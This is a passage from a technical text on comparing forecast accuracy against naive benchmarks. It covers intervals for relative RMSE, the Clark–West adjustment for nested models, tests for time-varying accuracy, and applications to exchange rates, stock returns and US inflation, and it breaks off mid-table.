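Both uses would benefit from a confidence interval for the relative RMSE. A p-value of 0.48 could come from a precise estimate close to 1 or from a very imprecise estimate of 0.84, and an interval would show which. It also avoids Kunst's objection to a null of exact equality, because it gives a range of plausible ratios without singling out 1.

A simple method uses the logarithm of the ratio, since a ratio of 0.5 and a ratio of 2 are equally far from 1 on a log scale. First divide each squared error by its own forecaster's MSE, and take the difference:

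$$u_t = \frac{e_t^2}{\text{MSE}} - \frac{(e^*_t)^2}{\text{MSE}^*}$$

These differences always average zero. Their variability gives the approximate standard error of the log of the relative RMSE:

$$s = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{\sum u_t^2}{n(n-1)}}$$

The limits of the interval are the relative RMSE divided by and multiplied by $\exp(t \times s)$, where $t$ is the critical value from the t-distribution. In the twelve-year example, the sum of the $u_t^2$ is 16.6, so $s$ is 0.177. With eleven degrees of freedom, $t$ is 2.20, and the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.57 to 1.25. The data are compatible with a model that cuts the RMSE by 43 per cent and with one that raises it by 25 per cent.

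For forecasts several periods ahead, the analyst should replace the variance of $u_t$ with its long-run variance. The warnings about negative estimates and persistence apply here too.

Even this interval may be too narrow for so short a sample. The interval from another method contains every ratio $r$ for which the Diebold–Mariano test, applied to $e_t^2 - r^2 (e^*_t)^2$, does not reject. In the example, this interval has a lower limit of 0.64 and no upper limit, because the benchmark's MSE is so uncertain. The two methods agree closely in long samples. When they disagree this much, there are too few forecasts for any method to give a precise interval.

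Bootstrapping over periods, as Shchur and colleagues did over tasks, avoids some of these approximations. For overlapping forecasts, the bootstrap has to resample blocks of neighbouring periods to preserve their correlation. But it can't add information that a short sample lacks. Ashley applied a two-stage bootstrap test to the 96 quarters of Dow Jones forecasts, using the second stage to estimate how uncertain the p-value was. Against the constant-growth forecast, the median p-value was 0.22, with the middle half of the estimates between 0.17 and 0.26.

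Readers of published work usually have only the ratio and the number of forecasts. For normal errors that are independent over time, they can use a rougher standard error:

$$s \approx \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho^2}{n}}$$

In the Dow Jones example, the two errors had a correlation of 0.83, so $s$ is 0.057. The interval is about 0.86 to 1.07 for the relative RMSE of 0.96 against constant growth, and about 0.82 to 1.02 for the 0.92 against zero growth. If a paper doesn't report the correlation, 0.9 is a reasonable first guess. The IMF's autumn forecasts of next year's world growth had a relative RMSE of 0.93 against the past average over about 27 years. With a correlation of 0.9, the interval would be roughly 0.78 to 1.11, so we can't tell from those years whether the IMF was better than the average at that horizon.

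This shortcut understates the standard error when a few periods have very large errors. In the twelve-year example it gives 0.13 instead of 0.18. Researchers who have the errors should therefore compute the interval from them and report it with the ratio and the number of forecasts, for example as "0.84 (95 per cent interval 0.57 to 1.25, 12 forecasts)".

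## Models that include the naive forecast as a special case

The Diebold–Mariano test takes the forecasts as given, but many forecasts come from a regression that contains its own benchmark. Suppose an economist predicts next month's change in the logarithm of an exchange rate, $y_{t+1}$, from the current gap between two countries' interest rates, $x_t$:

$$y_{t+1} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

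If both regression coefficients are zero, the exchange rate is a random walk without drift and the best forecast is no change. If only the slope $\beta_1$ is zero, the regression becomes the constant-growth forecast. Statisticians call such models nested because each smaller model is the larger one with some coefficients fixed, usually at zero.

Even if the smaller model is true, the economist has to estimate the larger model's extra coefficients, and the estimates are almost never exactly zero. These errors add noise to the larger model's forecasts that the naive forecast avoids. A relative RMSE above one is therefore the normal result for a useless predictor and common for a slightly useful one.

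### The cost of estimating coefficients

Suppose an economist estimates a regression with $k$ coefficients on $R$ observations, and the true value of every coefficient is zero. The outcome is then pure noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The forecast is unrelated to that noise, so its expected squared error is $\sigma^2$ plus the average squared forecast.

A constant on its own adds $\sigma^2/R$, the same penalty as for an unnecessary drift term in a benchmark. Every further coefficient adds about as much, so

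$$\frac{\text{MSE}_{\text{regression}}}{\text{MSE}_{\text{naive}}} \approx 1 + \frac{k}{R}$$

With five coefficients and 60 observations, the MSE ratio is 1.083 and the expected relative RMSE is about 1.04. In *Using Out-of-Sample Mean Squared Prediction Errors to Test the Martingale Difference Hypothesis*, Clark and West (2004) simulated 10,000 data sets that imitate monthly exchange rates and have no predictability. In each data set, they made 144 forecasts using a regression with a constant and one predictor, estimated on the latest 120 months. The regression had a higher MSE than the no-change forecast in 90 per cent of the data sets.

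### How much predictability a regression needs

Now suppose that the predictors do have some value. Let $R^2$ be the share of the outcome's variance that the regression would explain if the economist knew the true coefficients. This is the population R². (The plain $R$ is still the number of observations.) With estimated coefficients, the MSE as a share of the naive forecast's is about $(1 - R^2)(1 + k/R)$. The two forecasts are equally accurate when this equals 1, which gives a break-even value of

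$$R^2 = \frac{k}{R + k} \approx \frac{k}{R}$$

Here $k$ counts only the coefficients that the regression has and the benchmark doesn't.

| Extra coefficients | Observations | Expected relative RMSE if they are useless | Break-even R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1.008 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 120 | 1.004 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 60 | 1.041 | 7.7% |
| 5 | 120 | 1.021 | 4.0% |
| 5 | 240 | 1.010 | 2.0% |
| 20 | 240 | 1.041 | 7.7% |

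A model with five predictors that together explain 5 per cent of the variance has an expected relative RMSE of 1.01 when estimated on 60 observations and 0.99 when estimated on 120, although the predictors are equally good in both cases.

The table assumes that the economist uses a fixed number of observations, for example by dropping the oldest month whenever a new one arrives (a rolling window). If the economist keeps all the data (an expanding window), the coefficient estimates become more precise during the evaluation and the break-even value falls. Clark and McCracken (2009), in *Nested Forecast Model Comparisons*, derived the factor by which it falls, $\ln(1+\lambda)/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the number of forecasts divided by the number of observations used for the first forecast. With five coefficients, 60 initial observations and 120 forecasts, the factor is 0.55 and the break-even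 R² is about 4.4 per cent instead of 7.7.

These figures are approximate, and the true penalty is often larger. They assume stable coefficients, errors with constant variance, and predictors that behave the same way in the forecast period as in the estimation period.

Costantini and Kunst found the same trade-off without outside predictors. They simulated series in which each value depends on the previous value and the previous random shock, and compared the correct forecasting model with a simpler one that ignores the previous shock. With 50 observations, the simpler model forecast better over a sizeable range of true coefficients, including many where the previous shock mattered. The range was smaller with 100 observations.

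### Predictive content and forecast accuracy

A comparison of nested models can therefore address two questions, which researchers often mix up. The first is whether the extra variable has predictive content in the population, meaning that its true coefficient differs from zero. The second is whether the estimated regression forecasts more accurately than the naive method at the available sample size. A predictor below the break-even value has predictive content, but the estimated regression that includes it forecasts less accurately than the naive method.

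Costantini and Kunst give the example of forecasting a country's investment from its own past and an interest rate. If the interest rate has a small but real effect, a test of predictive content should detect it in a long enough sample. A forecaster with a short sample would still do better to leave the interest rate out.

| | Predictive content | Forecast accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | The extra coefficients are zero | Expected squared errors are equal, with estimated coefficients |
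| Expected MSE ratio under the null | About $1 + k/R$ | 1 |
| Population R² under the null | 0 | About $k/R$ |
| Who needs the answer | An economist testing a theory | A forecaster choosing a method |

### Why the usual critical values fail

The ordinary Diebold–Mariano critical values don't work for the null hypothesis of no predictive content. Under that null, the larger model's extra coefficients are zero, so at their true coefficients the two models make identical errors and the loss differential is zero in every period. In practice the differentials consist entirely of estimation noise, which shrinks as the estimation sample grows. Their mean and its standard error shrink at the same rate, so the ratio of the two doesn't converge to a normal distribution. The ratio is also centred below zero, because the noise makes the larger model less accurate.

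Clark and McCracken (1999), in *Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy and Encompassing for Nested Models*, derived the correct large-sample distributions for tests of this kind for one-period-ahead forecasts. The critical values depend on the number of extra coefficients, the ratio of forecasts to initial observations, and whether the estimation window is fixed, rolling or expanding.

With the ordinary critical values, the test rejects far too rarely. In Clark and West's simulations without predictability, a one-sided Diebold–Mariano test at the 10 per cent level rejected in 2 per cent of samples with 48 forecasts, in 0.3 per cent with 144 and in almost none with 1,200. The problem got worse with more forecasts because a longer series gives a more precise estimate of the larger model's disadvantage.

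A test that almost never rejects a true null hypothesis will also fail to reject many false ones. Clark and West repeated the exercise with a predictor that did have an effect, choosing coefficients that imply a population R² of about 2.5 per cent. With 240 forecasts, the Diebold–Mariano test rejected the null hypothesis in only 9 per cent of samples.

Clark and McCracken recommended testing for encompassing instead. One forecast encompasses another if the second adds no useful information to the first. Clark and McCracken used both kinds of test to check whether unemployment helps to predict American inflation, with 46 quarterly forecasts from 1987 to 1998. No test of equal MSE found a significant improvement from adding unemployment, even with the corrected critical values. All of the encompassing tests did, although one only marginally.

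### The Clark–West adjustment

Clark and West's solution is to estimate the penalty and remove it. Let $\hat{y}^*_t$ be the benchmark's forecast and $\hat{y}_t$ the larger model's, with errors $e^*_t$ and $e_t$. The adjusted loss differential is

$$f_t = (e^*_t)^2 - \left[e_t^2 - (\hat{y}^*_t - \hat{y}_t)^2\right]$$

The last term is the squared gap between the two forecasts. If the extra coefficients are zero, the gap is only noise, and its average square is how much this noise raises the larger model's MSE. The test statistic is the average of $f_t$ divided by its standard error. The test is one-sided because a useful predictor can only make this average positive.

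A little algebra gives an equivalent form:

$$f_t = 2\,e^*_t\,(\hat{y}_t - \hat{y}^*_t)$$

So $f_t$ is positive whenever the larger model's forecast is on the same side of the benchmark's forecast as the outcome, even if it overshoots the outcome by a lot. If the benchmark predicts 3, the larger model predicts 9 and the outcome is 4, the larger model's squared error is 25 and the benchmark's is 1, but $f_t$ is 12.

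*Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models* (Clark and West, 2006) extended the method to benchmarks with estimated coefficients, such as an average growth rate. The statistic isn't exactly normal in that case. But Clark and West compared the normal critical values with 400 sets of correct ones and found that 1.28, the value meant for a 10 per cent test, gives an actual false rejection rate between 5 and 10 per cent. In 48 simulated settings the median rate was 8 per cent, against 0.8 per cent for the unadjusted test.

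The approximation is worse for long horizons and short samples. With 120 overlapping forecasts made twelve months ahead, one of their simulated tests rejected 19 per cent of the time instead of the intended 10. A bootstrap, which estimates the critical value by simulating data without predictability, reduced this to 11 per cent.

### The adjustment in the twelve-year example

Suppose the model in the twelve-year example is a regression that contains the constant forecast of 3 per cent as a special case. The two forecasts differ in only six years, and in the other six every term is zero.

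| Year | Benchmark's error | Model's forecast minus benchmark's | Loss differential | Squared gap | Adjusted differential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 1 | −3 | 1 | −2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | −1 | −3 | 1 | −2 |
| 8 | 5 | 2 | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 1 | −1 | −3 | 1 | −2 |
| 11 | −2 | −1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Sum | | | 13 | 9 | 22 |

The adjustment raises the average differential from 13/12 = 1.08 to 22/12 = 1.83. The adjusted average has a standard error of 1.75 (dividing by $n-1$ in the variance), so the Clark–West statistic is about 1.05. This is below 1.28, and the one-sided p-value is about 0.15. The model departed from the benchmark in the right direction three times out of six, and 20 of the 22 points come from year 8.

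The result depends slightly on how the developer estimated the model. The benchmark stays at 3 per cent throughout, so the developer presumably also estimated the regression only once, before year 1. Clark and McCracken showed that the statistic is normal in large samples in that case, so 1.28 is the right critical value. If the developer had updated both forecasts every year, with one extra predictor, the correct large-sample critical value would have been between about 0.95 and 1.00 for typical sample splits, and the statistic of 1.05 would have just passed. Twelve forecasts are too few to rely on that difference.

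### A ratio above one with a significant test

The Clark–West statistic can be significant even when the larger model's forecasts were worse than the naive ones. To see why, split the gap between the two forecasts into a useful part, which reflects the true coefficients and has variance $v_s$, and estimation noise with variance $v_n$. If the estimates are right on average,

$$E(d_t) = v_s - v_n \qquad E(f_t) = 2v_s$$

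where $d_t$ is the ordinary loss differential. The relative RMSE is above one when the noise is larger than the useful part. The average of $f_t$ doesn't depend on the noise, although its standard error does.

Clark and West give an example with American GDP growth. The benchmark predicts growth from the previous quarter's growth, and the larger model adds four lags of an index of economic activity from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. They estimated both on rolling windows of 67 quarters and forecast the 80 quarters from 1985 to 2004. The larger model's MSE was 3.93 and the benchmark's was 3.89, a relative RMSE of 1.005. But the Clark–West statistic was 2.07, significant at the 5 per cent level. The average squared gap was about 1.05, so the formulas above give a useful part of about 0.5 and noise of about 0.55. The index contained information about future growth, but estimation noise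 cancelled out the gain in accuracy.

Someone who had used the larger model over those twenty years would have had slightly larger errors than someone who ignored the index. The significant statistic doesn't change that. However, it does suggest that a forecaster could use the index better, for example by moving the forecast part of the way back to the benchmark. If a forecaster keeps a share $w$ of the gap, the improvement in MSE over the benchmark is

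$$w\bar{f} - w^2\bar{g}$$

where $\bar{f}$ is the average adjusted differential and $\bar{g}$ is the average squared gap. The best share is $\bar{f}/(2\bar{g})$, which is below one half exactly when the relative RMSE is above one. For GDP growth it is 0.48, and it would have lowered the relative RMSE from 1.005 to about 0.97.

That share is calculated with hindsight, like the corrections that Mincer and Zarnowitz made to GNP forecasts. To show that the information is usable, a forecaster would have to choose $w$ from earlier data, use it to combine forecasts for later periods, and report the relative RMSE of the combined forecasts.

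### Testing the forecasting method

Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, argued that forecasters should test accuracy directly. They evaluate the whole forecasting method, including the model, how it is estimated and the length of the estimation window. A good model can forecast badly if its coefficients are estimated imprecisely, so a simple, wrong model may do better in the test than a complicated, correct one.

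Their approach requires an estimation window of limited length, such as the latest 120 months, so estimation noise never disappears, however many forecasts the evaluator collects. The loss differential keeps a positive variance even if the extra coefficients are zero, and the normal critical values apply to both nested and non-nested models. For forecasts from a rolling window, the ordinary Diebold–Mariano statistic is therefore a reasonable test of accuracy but a poor test of predictive content.

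Giacomini and White also tested whether information available at a given date could have predicted which method would do better. They illustrated the approach with three ways of forecasting from 146 American economic series, one, six and twelve months ahead. For four price indexes, none of the three was distinguishable from an autoregression. For four measures of real activity, the best was a Bayesian method that shrinks the coefficients. A method that kept only the apparently significant predictors did poorly on most variables, often worse than an autoregression or a random walk.

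The approach has a theoretical weakness. According to Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, Zhu and Timmermann showed in 2020 that Giacomini and White's null hypothesis can't hold with a rolling window unless observations further apart than the window's length are independent, which is a restrictive condition.

Clark and McCracken (2009) use a different approach, which also allows expanding windows. Their null hypothesis is the break-even condition above, in which the extra predictors help just enough to offset the estimation noise, so the two forecasts are equally accurate on average over the evaluation period. The critical values depend on unknown features of the data, so Clark and McCracken estimate them with a bootstrap in which the predictors have exactly the break-even strength.

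### Overlapping models

Two models can also overlap without one containing the other. For example, one regression might predict inflation from past inflation and unemployment, and another from past inflation and oil prices. If neither unemployment nor oil prices matter, both reduce to the same model, and the Diebold–Mariano statistic has the same problem as with nested models. If both matter, the usual critical values are fine, but an economist doesn't know in advance which case applies.

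Corradi and colleagues solve this by adding a small amount of random noise to both the numerator and the denominator of the Diebold–Mariano statistic. When the models really differ, the noise is negligible in large samples. When they coincide, the noise dominates and makes the statistic normally distributed. The same critical values are therefore valid for nested, overlapping and unrelated models. However, two analysts with the same data can get different results if their random draws differ. Applying the test to American bond returns, Corradi and colleagues found evidence that macroeconomic data improve forecasts, especially when the model uses a single summary of the data.

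Pincheira, Hardy and Muñoz (2021), in *Go wild for a while!*, use a similar idea to make the Clark–West statistic asymptotically normal.

All the adjustments for estimation noise require some knowledge of how the forecaster made the forecasts, which outsiders often lack. *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy* (Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga, 2026) proposes a test for that situation. It compares average losses over many windows, each so short relative to the whole evaluation period that estimation noise has a negligible effect. The test is meant to compare forecasters whose methods are private, such as the participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, rather than to determine whether a variable has predictive content.

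### Exchange rates

Exchange rates are the classic example of a series whose naive forecast is hard to beat. In 1983 Meese and Rogoff found that the leading economic models couldn't forecast the main dollar exchange rates better than a random walk at horizons of up to a year, even when the models used the actual future values of their explanatory variables.

Clark and West re-examined the question with the regression at the start of this section. They forecast monthly changes in four dollar exchange rates from the gap between one-month interest rates, using rolling windows of 120 months. The forecasts began in 1990 for the Canadian dollar and the yen and in 1985 for the Swiss franc and the pound, and all ended in October 2003.

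| Currency | Forecasts | Relative RMSE against no change | Diebold–Mariano statistic | Clark–West statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian dollar | 166 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 1.78 |
| Japanese yen | 166 | 1.01 | −0.52 | 1.24 |
| Swiss franc | 226 | 1.00 | −0.13 | 1.88 |
| British pound | 226 | 1.02 | −1.27 | 0.03 |

None of the Diebold–Mariano statistics, which test for differences in accuracy, is significant. An investor using these regressions would have forecast about as well as one who assumed no change. The Clark–West statistics, which test for predictive content, are significant at the 5 per cent level for the Canadian dollar and the Swiss franc. For the franc, though, the regression's MSE was 12.33 against 12.27 for no change, so its relative RMSE was slightly above one (1.002).

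The decomposition used for GDP growth shows that a forecaster could have gained little. The franc's average adjusted differential was 0.90 and its average squared gap 0.96, which implies a useful part of 0.45 and noise of 0.51. The noise is about 4 per cent of the MSE, more than twice the 1.7 per cent that $k/R$ gives for two coefficients and 120 months. One reason may be that the relationship was unstable. The yen's estimated slope, for example, ranged from −3.9 to −0.2 across windows. Even with the best share of the gap, chosen in hindsight, the franc's relative RMSE would have fallen only to 0.99.

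One would also expect this from a weak predictor. Clark and West ran simulations based on these exchange rates in which the predictor had a real effect. With 240 forecasts, the no-change forecast had the lower MSE in 47 per cent of samples, while the Clark–West test rejected the null at the 10 per cent level in 61 per cent. With 1,200 forecasts, or a hundred years of monthly data, the no-change forecast still had the lower MSE in a third of samples, although the test rejected in 98 per cent.

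Later research hasn't overturned the random walk as a benchmark. Barbara Rossi's 2013 survey concluded that predictability depends on the predictor, horizon, sample period and evaluation method, and that the random walk without drift is the toughest benchmark. More recently, Charles Engel and Steve Wu argued that standard models explain the dollar's movements in this century much better than they explain its movements in the 1970s and 1980s. But a model that explains this month's exchange rate with this month's interest rates and risk measures may not be able to forecast next month's. In the 2025 Reserve Bank of Australia paper discussed earlier, simple models significantly beat the last daily dollar rate only about as often as expected by chance.

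### Stock returns

For stock returns, the usual benchmark is the historical mean, the average past return in excess of a safe interest rate. A regression on a predictor such as the dividend–price ratio (dividends divided by the share price) includes this benchmark as the special case where the slope is zero.

Clark and West forecast the monthly excess return on the S&P 500 from January 1964 to December 2004, starting with 120 months of data. With rolling windows, the regression on the dividend–price ratio had a relative RMSE of 1.017 and a Clark–West statistic of 0.04, which is no sign of predictive content. With expanding windows, the relative RMSE was 1.006 and the statistic was 1.17. This statistic is below the normal 10 per cent critical value of 1.28 but above the more exact one in Clark and McCracken's tables, so the evidence is weak and depends on the estimation window.

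With only one extra coefficient and an expanding window, estimation error should have reduced accuracy very little. By the break-even formula, a population R² of about 0.3 per cent would have offset the loss. The actual loss was larger, probably because the dividend–price ratio moves slowly and fell far below its earlier range in the 1990s, so small errors in the slope produced large forecast errors.

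Ivo Welch and Amit Goyal's 2008 study tested a long list of published predictors and found that most would not have helped an investor with only the data available at the time to beat the historical mean. John Campbell and Samuel Thompson replied in the same year that simple restrictions improve the forecasts. These restrictions work by reducing estimation noise. For example, an investor can ignore a slope with the wrong sign or replace a negative forecast of the excess return with zero.

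Campbell and Thompson also argued that a very small R² can be valuable. Consider an investor who puts more into shares when the expected return is higher, in proportion to the expected excess return divided by its variance. Compared with an investor who always assumes the average return, this investor's average excess return is higher by a proportion of

$$\frac{R^2}{1-R^2} \times \frac{1+q^2}{q^2}$$

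where $q$ is the Sharpe ratio of shares, meaning their average excess return divided by its standard deviation. If the annual Sharpe ratio is 0.4, the monthly one is about 0.115 and $q^2$ is 0.013. A monthly R² of 0.5 per cent then raises the average excess return by about 38 per cent, and an R² of 1 per cent raises it by about 77 per cent. The gain is so large because $q^2$ is also tiny. Monthly returns are mostly noise, so even the average return, which is the reason to own shares at all, is small by comparison. The calculation ignores trading costs and assumes that the investor knows the true coefficients.

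An R² of 0.5 per cent corresponds to a relative RMSE of 0.9975, which would look like a failure in most forecasting tables. Such a small gain is also almost impossible to confirm. By the power formula in the previous section, a Diebold–Mariano test would need about 6,300 monthly forecasts, or over 500 years of data, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The Clark–West test would need about a quarter as many, because its statistic has twice the mean and about the same variance. Both figures leave out estimation noise, which makes detection harder.

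The simulations that Clark and West designed to resemble stock returns have the same problem. Clark and West put the R² at about 5 per cent, but the coefficients they list imply about 0.2 per cent. With windows of 120 months and 360 forecasts, the Clark–West test detected the real effect only 19 per cent of the time, and the unadjusted test 3 per cent. A non-significant result for a stock-return predictor is therefore weak evidence that the predictor has no value.

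Goyal, Welch and Athanasse Zafirov later repeated the exercise with data through 2021, adding 29 predictors that other researchers had proposed since the first study. Most of the predictors had lost their empirical support, and only a handful still performed reasonably well.

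## Evaluation periods, rare events and repeated searching

A predictor that worked in one period and failed in the next may have stopped working, or its early success may have been luck. A relative RMSE computed over both periods can't distinguish between these explanations, because it combines the squared errors from good and bad years. In the twelve-year example, a single year determines whether the ratio is above or below one.

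### One year out of twelve

Leaving out year 8, the boom year, raises the relative RMSE from 0.84 to 1.07, because the model's squared errors then add up to 23 and the benchmark's to 20. Leaving out any other single year gives a ratio between 0.80 and 0.87.

Analysts can find such years by plotting the running total of the loss differentials:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
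|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss differential | 0 | −3 | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| Running total | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 | −3 | 13 | 13 | 10 | 13 | 13 |

The line rises when the forecaster is more accurate and falls when the benchmark is. Its height at one date means little, but the change between two dates is the forecaster's total gain over that period, so a reader can score any part of the sample from the plot. A steady advantage makes the line climb fairly evenly. Here the line shows no net gain for seven years, jumps by 16, and then shows no net gain again. The model and the benchmark have exactly the same MSE in years 1–4 and again in years 9–12. A running total of this kind showed that the IMF's lead over average growth came entirely from 2003–09.

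Volatile periods have a large influence on the overall ratio. If an analyst divides the sample into parts, the MSE ratio for the whole is a weighted average of the ratios for the parts:

$$\frac{\text{MSE}_{\text{forecaster}}}{\text{MSE}_{\text{benchmark}}} = \sum_j w_j r_j^2$$

Here $r_j$ is the relative RMSE in part $j$, and $w_j$ is that part's share of the benchmark's total squared error. In the example, the relative RMSE is 1.00 in years 1–4, 0.76 in years 5–8 and 1.00 in years 9–12. The middle four years account for 31 of the benchmark's 45 points of squared error, so they have 69 per cent of the weight.

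### Leaving out a crisis

Whether 0.84 or 1.07 describes the model better depends on why it did well in year 8. Its highest forecast, 5, came in the year with the highest growth. The model may contain an indicator that rises before booms. If so, leaving out the boom removes the model's main contribution, and a finance ministry may care more about one boom than about eleven ordinary years. But the same twelve forecasts in random order would put the 5 in year 8 one time in twelve. With only one boom in the sample, the errors can't show whether the forecast reflected skill or chance. It would help to know how the model arrived at 5, and whether it had predicted earlier booms or raised false alarms.

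There is a good argument for leaving out events that nobody could have foreseen. Suppose the benchmark predicts 3 per cent growth, the model predicts 2.5, and an earthquake then reduces growth to −7. The benchmark's squared error is 100 and the model's is 90.25. This gain of 9.75 is larger than the model's gain in any year of the example except year 8, but it comes from a half-point difference in the forecasts that had nothing to do with earthquakes.

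But a rule that excludes years because of their outcomes favours the benchmark. If an evaluator drops every year in which growth was more than 4 points from its average, a forecast of average growth does well in the years that remain. In the example, this rule removes only year 8 and cuts the benchmark's RMSE from 1.94 to 1.35, but the model's only from 1.63 to 1.45. Evaluators should define exclusions by the type of event, before they see any errors, and publish the ratio both with and without the excluded years.

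### Tests for relative accuracy that changes over time

The Diebold–Mariano test concerns average accuracy over the whole period, so it can miss a forecaster who was better for ten years and worse for the next ten. Giacomini and Rossi, in *Forecast Comparisons in Unstable Environments*, published in 2010, proposed two tests for such cases. Their fluctuation test computes the statistic over a moving window of $m$ periods:

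$$F_t = \frac{1}{\hat{\sigma}\sqrt{m}} \sum_{s=t-m+1}^{t} d_s$$

Here $\hat{\sigma}$ is the long-run standard deviation of the loss differentials, estimated from the whole sample. The null hypothesis is that the two forecasters are equally accurate at every date. The analyst plots $F_t$ and rejects the null if the line ever crosses a critical value, which has to be higher than the usual 1.96 because the line has many chances to cross it. For a 5 per cent test with a window that covers 30 per cent of the sample, the critical value is about 3.0.

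With four-year windows, the largest sum of differentials in the example is 16 and $\hat{\sigma}$ is 4.89, so the highest value of $F_t$ is $16/(4.89 \times 2) = 1.64$. Even the best four years are nowhere near significant. (Twelve observations are far too few for the test, so this only illustrates the arithmetic.)

Giacomini and Rossi's other test is for a one-time reversal. The null is again equal accuracy throughout, but the alternative is that one forecaster was always better or that the better forecaster changed once, permanently. The analyst computes the statistic for each possible date of the change and takes the largest value. This test suits a sudden change, such as a new monetary policy, whereas the fluctuation test also allows relative accuracy to change gradually or reverse several times.

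A rejection by the fluctuation test doesn't prove that relative accuracy changed, because a constant advantage can also cause one (Richter and Smetanina, 2020, *Forecast Evaluation and Selection in Unstable Environments*). An earlier version of that paper, *Forecast Evaluation Tests* (Smetanina, 2018), adds that the test probably has low power because it uses only the data in each window, and that it shows which forecast was better at some point in the past, not which to rely on next. The analyst also chooses the window length, and Krueger's software for the test accepts anything from a tenth to nine-tenths of the sample.

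Richter and Smetanina use nearly all the loss differentials and, at each date, divide the estimated mean by the estimated standard deviation. This gives volatile periods less weight, which is a compromise between keeping a crisis in the sample and removing it. They also estimate the probability that each forecaster will have the smaller error in the next period. The two results can disagree if one forecaster has improved recently.

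### When the series becomes easier to forecast

The ratio can change even if the forecaster's errors stay the same. Suppose inflation is the sum of a part that the forecaster can predict and noise that nobody can. The benchmark is average inflation, so it misses both parts. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and the predictable part has variance $v$, then

$$\text{relative RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + v}}$$

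Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6 points. If the predictable part has a standard deviation of 1.8 points, the ratio is 0.32. If the economy becomes calmer and the predictable part's standard deviation falls to 0.2 points, the ratio is 0.95. The forecaster's RMSE is 0.6 in both periods, but the benchmark's falls from 1.90 to 0.63. Someone who saw only the ratios would conclude that the forecaster had lost nearly all skill.

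### US inflation from 1970 to 2004

Much of the research on this problem concerns US inflation, which economists traditionally forecast with the Phillips curve. Atkeson and Ohanian's *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?* (2001) compared such forecasts with a naive forecast that inflation over the next year will equal inflation over the past year. It found that none of the Phillips-curve forecasts was more accurate over the previous 15 years, and neither were the Federal Reserve's own. Stock and Watson's *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts* (2008) reports that Atkeson and Ohanian tried 264 versions of the Phillips curve for 1984–99, with relative RMSEs between 0.99 and 1.94. Trying many models normally makes the best one look too good, so a best result of 0.99 is strong evidence that these models offered little improvement over the naive forecast in those years.

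Results for the years before 1984 were different. In *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?*, Stock and Watson (2007) compared forecasts of inflation in the GDP price index, with an autoregression as the benchmark. The table shows four-quarter-ahead results for the autoregression, the naive average and a Phillips curve with the unemployment rate. I converted their MSE ratios to RMSEs.

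| | 1970–83 | 1984–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE of the autoregression (points) | 1.89 | 0.62 |
| RMSE of the naive average | 1.95 | 0.58 |
| RMSE of the Phillips curve | 1.77 | 0.75 |
| Phillips curve's relative RMSE against the autoregression | 0.94 | 1.22 |
| Phillips curve's relative RMSE against the naive average | 0.91 | 1.29 |

The Phillips curve's RMSE fell by more than half, but the benchmarks' errors fell more. Stock and Watson therefore describe inflation as easier to forecast, because errors are smaller, but also harder, because it is more difficult to improve on a simple method.

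Over the two periods combined, the Phillips curve has a relative RMSE of about 0.98 against the autoregression. This small gain comes from 1970–83, which contains 40 per cent of the quarters but about 86 per cent of the autoregression's squared errors. A forecaster who used the Phillips curve from 1984 onwards because of the combined ratio would have had an RMSE 22 per cent higher than the autoregression's.

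The formula above gives part of Stock and Watson's explanation. Unemployment and output varied less after the mid-1980s, so they accounted for less of the movement in inflation. That can raise the ratio to 1, but not to 1.22, so the relationship must also have changed, or the estimated coefficients must have been inaccurate. Stock and Watson found that the coefficients on past inflation had changed, but the evidence on unemployment's coefficients was mixed.

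How well the naive average forecasts also depends on the period and horizon. Stock and Watson model inflation as a slow-moving trend plus temporary noise. The typical quarterly shock to the trend was about 1.5 percentage points in 1970–83 and less than 0.2 points after 1990, while the noise hardly changed. When the trend is stable, averaging the past four quarters is close to the best way to forecast the next year's inflation from past inflation. One quarter ahead, the naive average's MSE was higher than the autoregression's by 95 per cent in 1970–83 and 22 per cent in 1984–2004.

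These papers also contain an example of the confusion between MSE and RMSE. For forecasts two years ahead, Stock and Watson's table gives a Phillips curve with capacity utilisation MSE ratios of 0.55 and then 1.52 against the autoregression. Their text describes its RMSE as 45 per cent lower and then 52 per cent higher, but the RMSE was 26 per cent lower and then 23 per cent higher.

Some economists doubt that the change was so large. *Has U.S. Inflation Really Become Harder to Forecast?* argues that it mostly disappears if the benchmark is an autoregression that lets inflation depend on its future as well as its past values. Sampling error is also large, since 1990–2003 contains only 14 non-overlapping year-ahead forecasts. Stock and Watson's survey cites a bootstrap study which found that much of the Phillips curve's decline as a forecasting tool could be due to chance.

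The survey concludes that the Phillips curve's success is "episodic". Its greatest success was predicting the fall in inflation in the early 1980s, after unemployment jumped. Stock and Watson ask what a forecaster should do on learning that unemployment is about to rise by two percentage points. Going by the average results, the forecaster should ignore the news, but Stock and Watson suspect that most would still lower their inflation forecasts. An evaluation period with few recessions contains little evidence on whether that would be a mistake.

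### Machine learning and the inflation of 2021–25

In *Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment* (2021), Medeiros, Vasconcelos and colleagues used 122 monthly economic series to forecast US consumer price inflation for 1990–2015. Their most accurate method was a random forest. The table shows RMSEs relative to a random walk.

| Forecast | Random forest | Autoregression | Stock and Watson's trend model |
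|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation one month ahead | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Six months ahead | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
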